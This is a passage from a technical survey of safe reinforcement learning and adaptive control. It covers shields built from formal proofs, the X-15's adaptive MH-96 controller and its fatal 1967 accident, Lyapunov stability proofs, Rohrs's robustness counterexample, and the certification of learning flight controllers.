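A person had to find the braking condition. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how a computer can construct a shield from a specification in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The learner opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. With $\mathbf{G}$ for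 "always", $\mathbf{X}$ for "at the next step" and steps of one second, half of the rule about the valve is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open}\wedge\mathbf{X}\,\text{closed})\rightarrow(\mathbf{XX}\,\text{closed}\wedge\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{closed})\big)$$

In words, whenever the valve closes, it stays closed for two more steps. The environment model gives only ranges for the flow rates. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open.

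The computer builds the shield in three stages:

1. It combines the specification and the model into a game between two players. One picks any change in the water level that the model allows, and the other picks the valve setting.
2. It starts with all the states that satisfy the specification and removes those from which the first player can force the game out of the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.
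3. In each remaining state, the shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and solving it takes less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres. When the level is low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds 4 litres, enough to last for three seconds after the valve closes.

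Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield prevents every violation as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also proved that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation no matter what the learner did.

The shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions before it chooses or correct its choice afterwards. Correction also works for a learner that was not designed to use a shield, but the designers must decide how to score an action that the shield has replaced. They can penalise it or credit it with the reward that the substitute earned. Either way, the learner may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

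Shields were tested on robots in small grid worlds, a simulated car driving round a block, a water tank and the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shielded learners never violated their specifications, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shields also tended to speed up learning, except in Seaquest, where they made no difference to the score. All of these environments are simple, and the model of the grid worlds was exact.

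### Shields from hybrid-systems proofs

A game with 602 states is a reasonable model of a tank, but a car's position and speed vary continuously. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, work with *hybrid systems*, in which a program makes decisions at intervals and differential equations describe the motion in between. Their theorems have the form

$$\text{init}\rightarrow[(\text{ctrl};\text{plant})^*]\,\text{safe}$$

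If the system starts in a state that satisfies "init", then "safe" is true after any number of rounds of control and motion. Here "ctrl" is a set of permitted actions rather than a single policy, so it leaves the learner something to optimise. The proof assistant KeYmaera X checks the proof, and a method called ModelPlex turns the formula into two tests that run in every cycle:

- The *controller monitor* tests whether an action is among those the proof permits.
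- The *model monitor* tests whether the last observed movement fits the differential equations.

While the observed movements fit the model, the learner can choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. If a movement doesn't fit, the learner is allowed to choose any action, because the proof no longer applies and the monitor may permit the wrong actions. Fulton and Platzer proved that every state the learner reaches is safe if the environment is "accurately modeled", meaning that every permitted action has an effect that the model's equations allow.

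Their experiments used a simulated cruise control that has to follow another car without hitting it or losing it. The learner kept a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states, all of which made it possible to avoid a crash. They then repeated the experiment in a simulator that moved the cars two units closer together in 5% of steps, a movement the model does not allow.

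| Simulator | Learner | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | Shielded | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Fits the model | Unshielded | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With disturbances | Shielded | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With disturbances | Unshielded | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The shield eliminated the crashes, but the shielded car fell too far behind the car in front from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the unshielded car, but in their figures it did so more than five times as often. The shielded car followed steadily in 3.7% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the unshielded car. The unshielded learner was a weak baseline, since it still crashed from most starting states after training.

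No theorem covers the runs with disturbances, so their low number of crashes is only an experimental result. When disturbances occurred in half of all steps, the shielded policy crashed from 41 starting states. Rewarding the learner for returning to states that fit the model reduced this to 34.

### A shield that measures the brakes

The designers of the braking shield could assume the worst road. The required distance would rise from 42.8 m to 53 m for a wet road with braking at 4 m/s², and to 206 m for ice, on which a car might brake at only 1 m/s². If the designers assumed ice, the car would have to keep the 206 m distance in dry weather too.

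Feng and colleagues use a shield that is conservative at first and becomes less restrictive as data come in. In one of their models, the actual acceleration is $\theta u+\varphi$, where $u$ is the acceleration that the controller commands and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. The proof is *parametric*, meaning that it treats bounds on the unknowns as variables and holds for any correct bounds. If $\theta$ is at least $\underline{\theta}$ and $\varphi$ is at most $\bar\varphi$, the brakes achieve a deceleration of at least $\underline{\theta}B-\bar\varphi$, which the shield uses in the braking condition. The designers finish the proof before the system runs, and only the values of the bounds change afterwards. They must also prove that tightening a bound never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

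The bounds come from noisy measurements. In a simplified version with a single unknown, the braking rate $b$, the shield takes $n$ readings with average $\bar y$. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$

$$b\;\ge\;\bar y-\frac{z_\varepsilon\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

where $z_\varepsilon$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ it is about 4.75. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 m/s². A single reading of 4 m/s² guarantees only 1.6 m/s², so the shield must allow 123 m for stopping from 20 m/s. A hundred readings with the same average guarantee 3.76 m/s², and the stopping distance falls to 53 m, close to the true 50 m.

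Each new bound has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The shield subtracts $\varepsilon$ from a *safety budget*, the total probability of failure that the designers accept. With a budget of one in a thousand and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the shield can make 1,000 updates, after which it keeps its last bounds. The probability that any bound is ever wrong is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so the whole run, however long, is safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget. A learner can also work out when updates are most useful, and the safety guarantee still holds if poor timing reduces performance.

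The guarantee depends on several assumptions about the data:

- The noise in different readings is independent and has a known distribution. It need not be Gaussian, because there are more cautious formulas for other distributions.
- The choice of readings, and of how much weight each gets, doesn't depend on their values. Otherwise the learner could keep the readings that make the brakes look good and discard the rest.
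- The shield doesn't use a reading again in a later cycle, because the states the system has reached since then may depend on that reading.

The shield enforces the last two assumptions itself, but the designers have to establish the first. Suppose a faulty sensor overstates every reading of the braking rate by 0.5 m/s². Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the readings share, so a hundred readings would average 4.5 m/s² and give a "guaranteed" rate of 4.26 m/s², which is more than the car can achieve. The shield would then allow 47 m for a stop that takes 50 m.

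The unknowns must also stay constant. A car that measured its brakes on a dry road and then reached a wet one would still rely on the dry-road value, because the bounds only get tighter. Another of the models lets the unknown slope of the track vary with position, but the designers must know how quickly it can vary. At the edge of a wet patch, braking could change too abruptly for any reasonable limit.

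Feng and colleagues compared three learners in simulation: one with no shield, one with an adaptive shield, and one with a fixed shield that ignored new measurements. Neither shielded learner ever crashed. The table gives averages over three training runs, and the return is the total reward after training.

| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Return without a shield | Return with adaptive shield | Return with fixed shield |
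|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge in the dark | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The adaptive shield recovered at least half of the return lost with the fixed one, and in most tasks nearly all of it. It requires more work from the designers, who have to write the model and the rules for using measurements. The four case studies behind the table required proofs of 32 statements. KeYmaera X could prove 27 of them automatically or with a trivial hint, and an experienced user can prove the others in under an hour. Shielding took up less than 15% of the training time.

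### When the model is wrong

The theorems still hold on the wet road, because they assume that the environment behaves as the model allows. In the games that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the shield wins automatically once the environment does something the model excludes. They call the need for a model the main downside of their method but consider it unavoidable, because without one a learner could find out which actions are unsafe only by trying them. That does not help where mistakes cannot be undone.

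The model can omit details, however, as long as it includes everything the environment might do that affects safety. For example, the tank shield's model can leave out how much energy the heater uses, and the braking shield's model can leave out the car's route.

The model monitor only partly addresses the errors that remain. On the wet road, the car's speed falls by 0.4 m/s in the first cycle of braking instead of 0.5 m/s. The monitor detects the difference at once, but by then it is too late to stop before the obstacle. The car may have accelerated normally until then, so nothing would have revealed the problem earlier. If the driver or the learner had tried the brakes 100 m from the obstacle, the same alarm would have come in time. Someone must also have decided in advance what the car does after an alarm, which the theorem doesn't cover.

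Similar monitors have been useful on real hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris. Its developers deliberately introduced faults, which the monitors detected. Tests on the physical arm revealed limitations that had not appeared in simulation.

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) points out that an inaccurate shield may also block safe actions, including the best ones.

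### When no action is safe

The theorems assume a start from which safety is still possible, because a car that starts 30 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s will crash whatever the shield does. The proof must also show that the system never runs out of safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues remove dead ends when they solve the game, while Feng and colleagues require a separate proof that every state the shield may reach has at least one permitted action, which in the braking example is always to brake.

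A shield that blocks every action with any risk works if a risk-free action is always available. Under a loose model of city traffic, every action carries some risk, so the shield would block them all. The usual solution is to tolerate a small probability of failure. The method in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes the risk of each action over a limited number of future steps and blocks those above a threshold. If every action is above the threshold, the shield allows the least risky one, so the learner can always act, but that action may still be unsafe.

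Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk, because small risks can add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can in general both keep the total risk below a limit and leave every sufficiently safe policy alone. To see why, suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms. In each room it can either wait or take an action that is certain to destroy it, and the specification permits at most a 50% chance of destruction. A robot that takes the fatal action only in the left room satisfies the specification, and so does one that takes it only in the right room. A shield that leaves both of these robots alone has to allow the fatal action in both rooms, so it also allows a robot that takes it in both and is certain to be destroyed.

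Heck and colleagues therefore use shields that keep the total risk below the limit but block some acceptable policies. These shields start out strict and allow more as they process records of what the agent has done, but they may need many records to become permissive.

### Safe without progress

An agent can satisfy its safety specification without doing its task. A parked car, for example, always satisfies the braking specification. Fulton and Platzer note that their cruise control could satisfy its own specification by always increasing the distance to the car in front, and their shielded learner did mostly fall behind. The robot looking for a bridge is a clearer example. Its fixed shield kept it out of the river but also prevented it from learning to cross. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

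The learner is responsible for making progress, and a shield helps mainly by blocking as few actions as possible. A shield can enforce progress if there is a deadline, as one did for the submarine in Seaquest, because a finite run is enough to show that the submarine surfaced too late. This requires a guarantee from the model that the deadline is achievable. A shield cannot enforce a requirement such as "the car gets better at driving", and researchers have developed separate monitors of learning progress for this.

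An agent trained without a shield doesn't reliably learn to behave safely. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to avoid slipping into lava. Without a shield, the agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. Agents with a shield earned high rewards early and had only a few accidents, which the shield's risk threshold allowed.

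### What a shielded learner converges to

A shield changes the effects of actions, so the learner solves a different problem from the one its designers specified. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on all such processes also converges on this one. This requires that the learner can observe the shield's state and that the shield's rule for choosing substitute actions stays fixed. An adaptive shield changes over time, so Feng and colleagues include the current bounds and the remaining budget in the state that the learner observes.

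A shielded learner can converge on a path that isn't the best one. In the larger of the two grid worlds, the only version that found the best path could propose three actions in order of preference and got no penalty when the shield rejected them. The versions with penalties or a single proposal settled on worse paths.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policy in an environment with a perfect shield, combined with that shield, earns as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never fails, though an unsafe policy might earn more. A perfect shield replaces an action only if the action could lead to a state from which failure may be unavoidable. The proof also requires that the environment and the shield do not change, that rewards are bounded, and that every training run starts in a safe state.

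Calculating a perfect shield exactly is practical only for up to about six continuous variables, and the simulated car that Oh and colleagues used had more than 40 observations, so they approximated the shield in two ways. One version simulated the consequences of each action and checked that the car could still come to a stop. This version had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The other used a neural network to estimate safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than with no shield. With either version, the final rewards were at least as high as without a shield.

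These results apply to a policy that keeps its shield. In the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents kept much of their performance when the shield was switched off after 1,000 training episodes, but they began to violate the safety specification. Phasing the shield out instead did not prevent all violations.

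## Adaptive flight control

A shield limits the damage a learner can do, but its proof doesn't cover the learning itself. Control engineers have proved theorems about learning, although only for simple learners. They study *adaptive controllers*, which adjust their own parameters while in use. The parameters are usually *gains*, numbers that determine how strongly the controller reacts to an error. Aircraft were an early application, because the same movement of a tail surface has a large effect in dense air at high speed and almost none near the edge of the atmosphere.

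### How the MH-96 set its own gain

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. Of the three X-15s, only the X-15-3 had an adaptive controller, the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up on its 65th flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) reports that no other flight accident had killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

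NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 worked. A simple electronic model computed how fast the aircraft should rotate in response to the pilot's stick. The controller multiplied the difference between this rate and the measured rate by a gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly. With a high gain, the aircraft follows the model closely. If the gain is too high, each correction overshoots and the aircraft oscillates. The highest gain that avoids this, the critical gain, changes with speed and altitude, and the MH-96 looked for it by trial and error:

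1. A filter picked out the part of the controller's output at the frequencies where an oscillation would appear.
2. If this part was stronger than a fixed threshold, the controller lowered the gain.
3. Otherwise it raised the gain.

The designers therefore didn't need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. Engineers once coated one half of the horizontal tail with an experimental material that made it an inch thicker than the other half, and the aircraft handled as before. The MH-96 was most useful during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

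The method works if oscillation is the only source of signals at those frequencies and if every oscillation produces such a signal. Neither condition always held in flight. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements also produced signals at those frequencies, which made the controller lower the gain unnecessarily. The opposite error was more dangerous. Large commands pushed the electronics to their limits, which hid the oscillation from the filter, so the controller raised the gain above the critical value. The oscillation then grew until the surfaces were moving at their maximum speed of 26° per second, after which it sustained itself. Because the X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, the pilot could then lose control of one or the other. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

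### The last flight of the X-15-3

The sequence below comes from a later NASA account by Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Minutes and seconds after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | The motor of an experiment in the right wing tip starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system for almost three minutes |
| 1:21 | Adams reports warning lights for his computer and instruments |
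| 1:33 | He begins a planned rocking of the wings, which goes too far, and the nose starts to drift to the right |
| 2:44 | The aircraft passes the top of its climb at about 261,000 ft |
| 2:58 | Adams switches to manual control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 begins to oscillate and drives the control surfaces back and forth at full speed |
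| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Barshi and colleagues attribute the accident to a series of failures. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment. Adams had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance and probably couldn't tell. His main instrument had two display modes, and he seems to have read one as the other. Ground control had evidence of the malfunctions but kept assuring him that he was on course. The final oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and it probably would not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate at or near its maximum gain.

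### Flying a modern controller through the failure

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstructed the flight by simulating the aircraft and the MH-96, to find out how a controller with a stability proof would have performed. They had no flight recordings, so they relied on a transcript of the radio traffic and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the simulation.

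The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and dived in a spin, while the MH-96's gain oscillated. Unlike the real aircraft, the simulated one did not rock its wings excessively and never came out of its spin. Dydek and colleagues suggest that the real pilot recovered with techniques their simulation couldn't represent.

They then replaced the MH-96 with their own controller, which combined a conventional controller, designed for ten points along the planned path, with adaptive gains. It measured more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96 did, and they gave it the limits of each surface's movement. When a surface reached its limit, the controller calculated how much of the error this caused and didn't learn from that part. With the same 80% loss, the new controller completed the flight about as well as it did without a failure,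 although the surfaces were at or near their limits for long periods.

Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. Their evidence is one planned path and one failure that they chose. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, used reconstructed flight data and emphasise failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments that affected the pilot's decisions. A better adaptive controller cannot correct a pilot who steers by a misread instrument, but it might have prevented the final oscillation, which began after Adams had recovered from the spin. Proving that it would have done so requires a model that limits how fast the control surfaces can move, but the actuator model that Dydek and colleagues describe limits only how far they can move.

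### A stability proof in one variable

Nobody had proved that the MH-96 was stable. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) credits Butchart and Shackcloth with the first method for designing a stable adaptive controller from a Lyapunov function, in 1966. Full proofs of stability for several important types of adaptive controller came only at the end of the 1970s, and they held only under ideal conditions.

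The standard argument fits in a few lines when there is only one variable. Let $x$ be the quantity to control, such as the aircraft's rate of rotation, and let $u$ be the control. A dot marks a rate of change over time. The plant is

$$\dot x=ax+u$$

where $a$ is a constant that the designer does not know. If $a$ is positive, the plant is unstable, because $x$ grows by itself when there is no control. The *reference model* describes how the designer would like the plant to respond to a command $r$:

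$$\dot x_m=-x_m+r$$

The controller applies $u=-kx+r$ with an adjustable gain $k$. If the designer knew $a$, they could set $k=a+1$, and the plant would behave exactly like the reference model. Instead, the controller adjusts $k$ according to the error $e=x-x_m$:

$$\dot k=g\,e\,x$$

Here $g$ is a positive number that sets the speed of learning. If $x$ is positive and larger than it should be, then $k$ rises and the controller pushes $x$ down harder. Subtracting the reference model from the plant shows how the error evolves:

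$$\dot e=(a-k)x+x_m=-e-(k-a-1)x$$

The Lyapunov function adds a penalty for the tracking error to a penalty for the error in the gain:

$$V=\frac{e^2}{2}+\frac{(k-a-1)^2}{2g}$$

Its rate of change is

$$\dot V=e\dot e+\frac{(k-a-1)\,\dot k}{g}=-e^2-(k-a-1)ex+(k-a-1)ex=-e^2$$

The learning rule is designed so that the two terms containing the unknown $a$ cancel. $V$ can then never increase, so neither the error nor the gain can grow without limit. Since $V$ decreases at the rate $e^2$ but can't fall below zero, the integral of $e^2$ over all time is at most the initial value of $V$. If the command $r$ is bounded, the error also can't change arbitrarily fast, which rules out an endless series of ever shorter spikes. The error must therefore approach zero, by Barbalat's lemma. The proof works for every value of $a$, however unstable the plant.

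Suppose $a=2$, $g=1$ and $r=0$, and the system starts with $x=1$, $x_m=0$ and $k=0$. The ideal gain is 3. At first the gain is too low, so $x$ grows. It peaks at about 2.24 when $k$ reaches 2, then falls towards zero while $k$ settles at about 4.24. The tracking error converges to zero, as the theorem guarantees, but it more than doubles first.

A higher learning rate reduces the peak. With $g=100$, $x$ rises only to 1.02, but the gain ends up at about 12.2, four times the ideal value. Too high a gain does no harm in this model, but in a real aircraft it can cause the kind of oscillation that the MH-96 produced.

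### Why the gain need not be right

The gain $k$ settled at 4.24 instead of 3, because the proof doesn't guarantee that it reaches the correct value. $\dot V = -e^2$ doesn't depend on $k$, so $V$ can stop falling while $k$ is still wrong. Once $x$ is zero, every gain above 2 keeps it there, and the data no longer distinguish one gain from another.

The gain does converge to the right value if the signal keeps carrying enough information. *Persistent excitation* is the formal condition. For one unknown, it requires some length of time $T$ and some positive number $\alpha$ such that

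$$\int_t^{t+T}x(\tau)^2\,d\tau\;\ge\;\alpha\quad\text{for every } t$$

This means $x$ must not decay to zero. A constant command $r=1$ is enough here, because $x$ then approaches 1 and an incorrect gain would produce an error the controller could detect.

With more unknowns, the signal also has to vary. Suppose the designer doesn't know how effective the control is either, and uses $u=-kx+lr$ with two adjustable gains. During steady flight with $x=r=1$, the control is $l-k$. Gains of $k=3$ and $l=4$ then have the same effect as $k=103$ and $l=104$, so data from steady flight can't determine which pair is right. That requires a changing command, such as a regular oscillation of the stick. Level cruise provides little variation, and deliberately shaking the aircraft so that the controller can learn makes the flight rough.

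Persistent excitation also makes the errors shrink exponentially, which lets the system tolerate some effects that the model omits. Without it, small disturbances can slowly move the gains away from good values while the aircraft appears to fly normally. When the gains have moved far enough, the system becomes unstable and oscillates. The oscillation supplies the missing excitation, so the controller relearns suitable gains and the oscillation stops until the gains drift too far again. Engineers call this *bursting*. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) showed that it affects a wide class of learning rules and derived a lower limit on how badly they can perform in the worst case.

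### Rohrs's counterexample

The worked proof assumes that the plant has exactly the stated form. Real plants also contain faster effects that designers usually ignore, such as the delay of an actuator or the bending of a wing. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, studied what these do to adaptive controllers with stability proofs. Their best-known plant is

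$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

In this standard control-engineering notation, each factor describes one stage of the plant's response. The first stage is slow, with a time constant of one second, and the controller's designer knows its form. The second, which the designer has neglected, responds about 15 times as fast, and any oscillation in it dies out almost at once. A controller with fixed gains, designed for the first stage alone, would control the complete plant without difficulty. In these units the correct feedback gain is 1, and the plant remains stable up to a gain of about 17.

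Rohrs and colleagues simulated the adaptive controller with several inputs. The angular frequency in a term such as $\sin 16.1t$ is 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second.

| Command | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3+1.85\sin 16.1t$ | None | Unstable |
| $0.3+2.0\sin 8t$ | None | Stable |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | Unstable |
| 2 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | Output appears to settle, but a gain drifts until the system is unstable |
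| 0 | Constant 3 | The same |

In one of the two mechanisms, the neglected stage helps to delay the plant's response by half a cycle at 16.1 radians per second, so corrections arrive with the wrong sign and reinforce the error. Designers can partly avoid this by keeping such frequencies out of the commands.

The other mechanism, drift, can occur at any frequency. The learning rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the result over time. If both contain an oscillation of the same frequency, their product usually has a nonzero average, so the sum grows without limit. Under the ideal assumptions the error dies out, which prevents this growth, but a persistent disturbance sustains the error.

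The one-variable example shows how the proof breaks down. Suppose that the sensor reads too high by a constant $d$, and that the controller uses these readings for both the error and the control. The same calculation now gives

$$\dot V=-e^2-a\,d\,e$$

When the error is small and opposite in sign to $ad$, this is positive, so $V$ increases. With $a=2$, $g=1$ and $r=0$, the measured error settles at roughly $-2d/(k-2)$. It never reaches zero, so $k$ keeps rising and is about $2+(12d^2t)^{1/3}$ after time $t$.

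If the plant had only one stage, this drift would be harmless. With the fast stage from Rohrs's plant added, the system becomes unstable once $k$ exceeds about 22.7. A sensor error of 1 drives $k$ to this limit in about 12 minutes, and an error of 0.1 does so in about 20 hours. An error ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as long, which agrees with the rule that Rohrs and colleagues give. With the smaller error, a one-hour test flight would not reveal the instability.

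Rohrs and colleagues found the same problems in every class of adaptive controller they analysed, and filtering the signals didn't solve them. They concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". Their theorems concern the unlimited growth that the learning rule produces. They argued partly informally that this growth leads to instability, and supported the argument with simulations. They corrected some of their earlier simulations after others found errors, but their conclusion remained the same.

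### Making the learning rule robust

The stability theorems were correct, but they required the designer to know things that nobody knows about a real machine, such as the plant's relative degree, which determines how directly the control affects the output. A fast stage left out of the model changes the relative degree. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that even small neglected delays of this kind make the technical condition behind the proofs fail.

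When the controller learns slowly compared with the plant's movements, stability depends on which frequencies dominate the signals. At low frequencies, the stage left out of the model causes little delay, and the learning rule moves the gain in the right direction on average. At high frequencies, the delay can exceed a quarter of a cycle, which gives the average adjustment the wrong sign. A designer can therefore get a useful guarantee without knowing the fast dynamics exactly, as long as most of the signal is at frequencies where the model is accurate.

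Other researchers changed the learning rule, often by adding a *dead zone*, which stops the learning while the error is small. In the example with the faulty sensor, $V$ can increase only while the error is smaller than $ad$. If the designer knows that $a$ is at most 3 and the sensor error is at most 0.1, the controller can stop adjusting $k$ whenever the measured error is below 0.3. The gain then no longer drifts, but the controller also stops improving once the error is below 0.3, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the error vanishes.

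Another change is to limit the gains. The controller that Dydek and colleagues tested has a term that shrinks its adaptive parameters when they exceed a preset size. In the one-variable example, a ceiling of 10 would keep $k$ well below the dangerous value of 22.7. But the ideal gain is $a+1$, so the designer must know in advance that $a$ is no more than 9. The original theorem covered every value of $a$, and both changes give up some of that generality for a guarantee that holds under some disturbance.

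Neither helps if the control is too weak. The original proof allows $u$ to be as large as necessary, and in the run that started from $x=1$, $u$ reached a magnitude of about 6. If the actuator limits $u$ to a magnitude of 1, then with $a=2$ and $r=0$ any $x$ above 0.5 grows whatever the controller does. For an unstable aircraft, a stability theorem that takes actuator limits into account can therefore apply only to a limited range of starting states.

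Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, judges that practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control, because several methods had flaws that nobody noticed at first and that usually caused unexpected instability. An early example is the MIT rule, which adjusts gains in the direction that seems to reduce the squared error and sometimes fails unpredictably. Anderson describes Rohrs's counterexample as an attempt to disqualify every adaptive algorithm, and thinks engineers will trust the technology only if they understand such failures and have remedies for them.

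Anderson also discusses a problem specific to learning in a closed loop. The controller may learn a model of the plant that is accurate enough only for controllers similar to the one in use when the data were collected. A large change based on this model may then make the controller unstable, even though the model fitted all the data.

### From a stability proof to an aircraft certificate

Engineers continued to use adaptive control after the X-15. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller for the agency's Space Launch System rocket that borrows concepts from the MH-96's design. Boeing has used adaptive control in guided bombs. But no commercial aircraft used adaptive flight controllers of this type when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016).

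NASA and Honeywell carried out the study, which does not represent FAA policy. It explains why the usual way of approving aircraft software is difficult to apply. Engineers normally specify the correct behaviour, predict the output for each test and check that the software produces it. An adaptive controller's output also depends on what it has learned so far. Its parameters can take infinitely many values, and a tester may not know the current ones, so the correct output for a test is unclear. Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004) had reached a stronger conclusion in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*, that traditional methods of testing and proving could not certify such systems at all.

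Wilkinson and colleagues think that certification is possible if engineers begin with the whole system and rely more on mathematical analysis and less on tests. They took as their example a flight controller that updates its parameters only when something triggers it, such as a failure or a command from the pilot. They set five objectives for it:

- The learning algorithm and the closed loop are stable and converge. Engineers establish this during development, for instance with a Lyapunov proof, and write down its assumptions.
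- Stability and convergence also hold in operation. Monitors check for violated assumptions, for loss of stability and for learned parameters outside their permitted range.
- The adaptive part controls the aircraft only when appropriate.
- Switching it on or off doesn't jolt the aircraft.
- It doesn't learn from noise or drift away from a good solution when the signals contain too little information.

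The last of these covers bursting and the drift in Rohrs's simulations. The study recommends a dead zone for it and also suggests updating the parameters only when there is enough excitation.

If a monitor raises an alarm, the system switches to a recovery mode that the engineers specified in advance. The choice of quantities to monitor matters a great deal. In two of Rohrs's simulations, the output looked settled for a long time while a gain was drifting towards instability. A monitor that checked for large oscillations would have raised the alarm only at the end, whereas a limit on the gain could have stopped the drift early. The X-15-3 broke up 17 seconds after its oscillation began.

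A program can easily check whether a gain or a sensor reading is within its range, but some assumptions are harder to monitor. For example, a program can't directly check that the model includes all of the aircraft's important fast dynamics. Evidence of missing dynamics may appear only when the gain is already too high, so engineers still need to test the actual aircraft. Before the first flight of the MH-96, such tests showed that the tail surfaces could resonate, and the designers had to add a filter and reduce the range of gains.

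Wilkinson and colleagues did not complete a certification, even on paper. They left part of their comparison with the software standard unfinished. They also had no method for dividing the possible learned states into a manageable number of groups or for measuring how many of those states a set of tests covers. They recommended trying the whole approach on a real adaptive system.

### Aviation rules in 2026

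The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for machine learning in aviation. In November 2025 it published its first formal proposal on the trustworthiness of AI. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal deals with AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It covers supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data). EASA intends to add reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for actions) later. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

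EASA has also drafted technical guidance that goes further than the proposed rules. It describes the third issue of its concept paper on AI as an extension to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. This third issue was still a proposal in September 2026, when EASA (2026) presented its approach to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific.

These categories describe how a system learns, but not whether it keeps learning in service. Engineers can train a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze it before it flies, in which case it raises the same questions as the frozen collision-avoidance networks. A controller like the MH-96 changes after approval, so a regulator would have to approve a learning rule and the limits on what it can learn. Adding reinforcement learning to the framework doesn't by itself settle how to do that.

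## Q-learning and its machine-checked convergence proof

*Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in 1989, needs no model of its environment, only a finite set of states and actions, whereas adaptive flight controllers learn a few gains for a plant whose form the designer mostly knows. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, November 2025) gave the first machine-checked proof that Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct values when the data come from a continuous run of experience. The theorem covers the learning rule and the environment together.

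### The update rule

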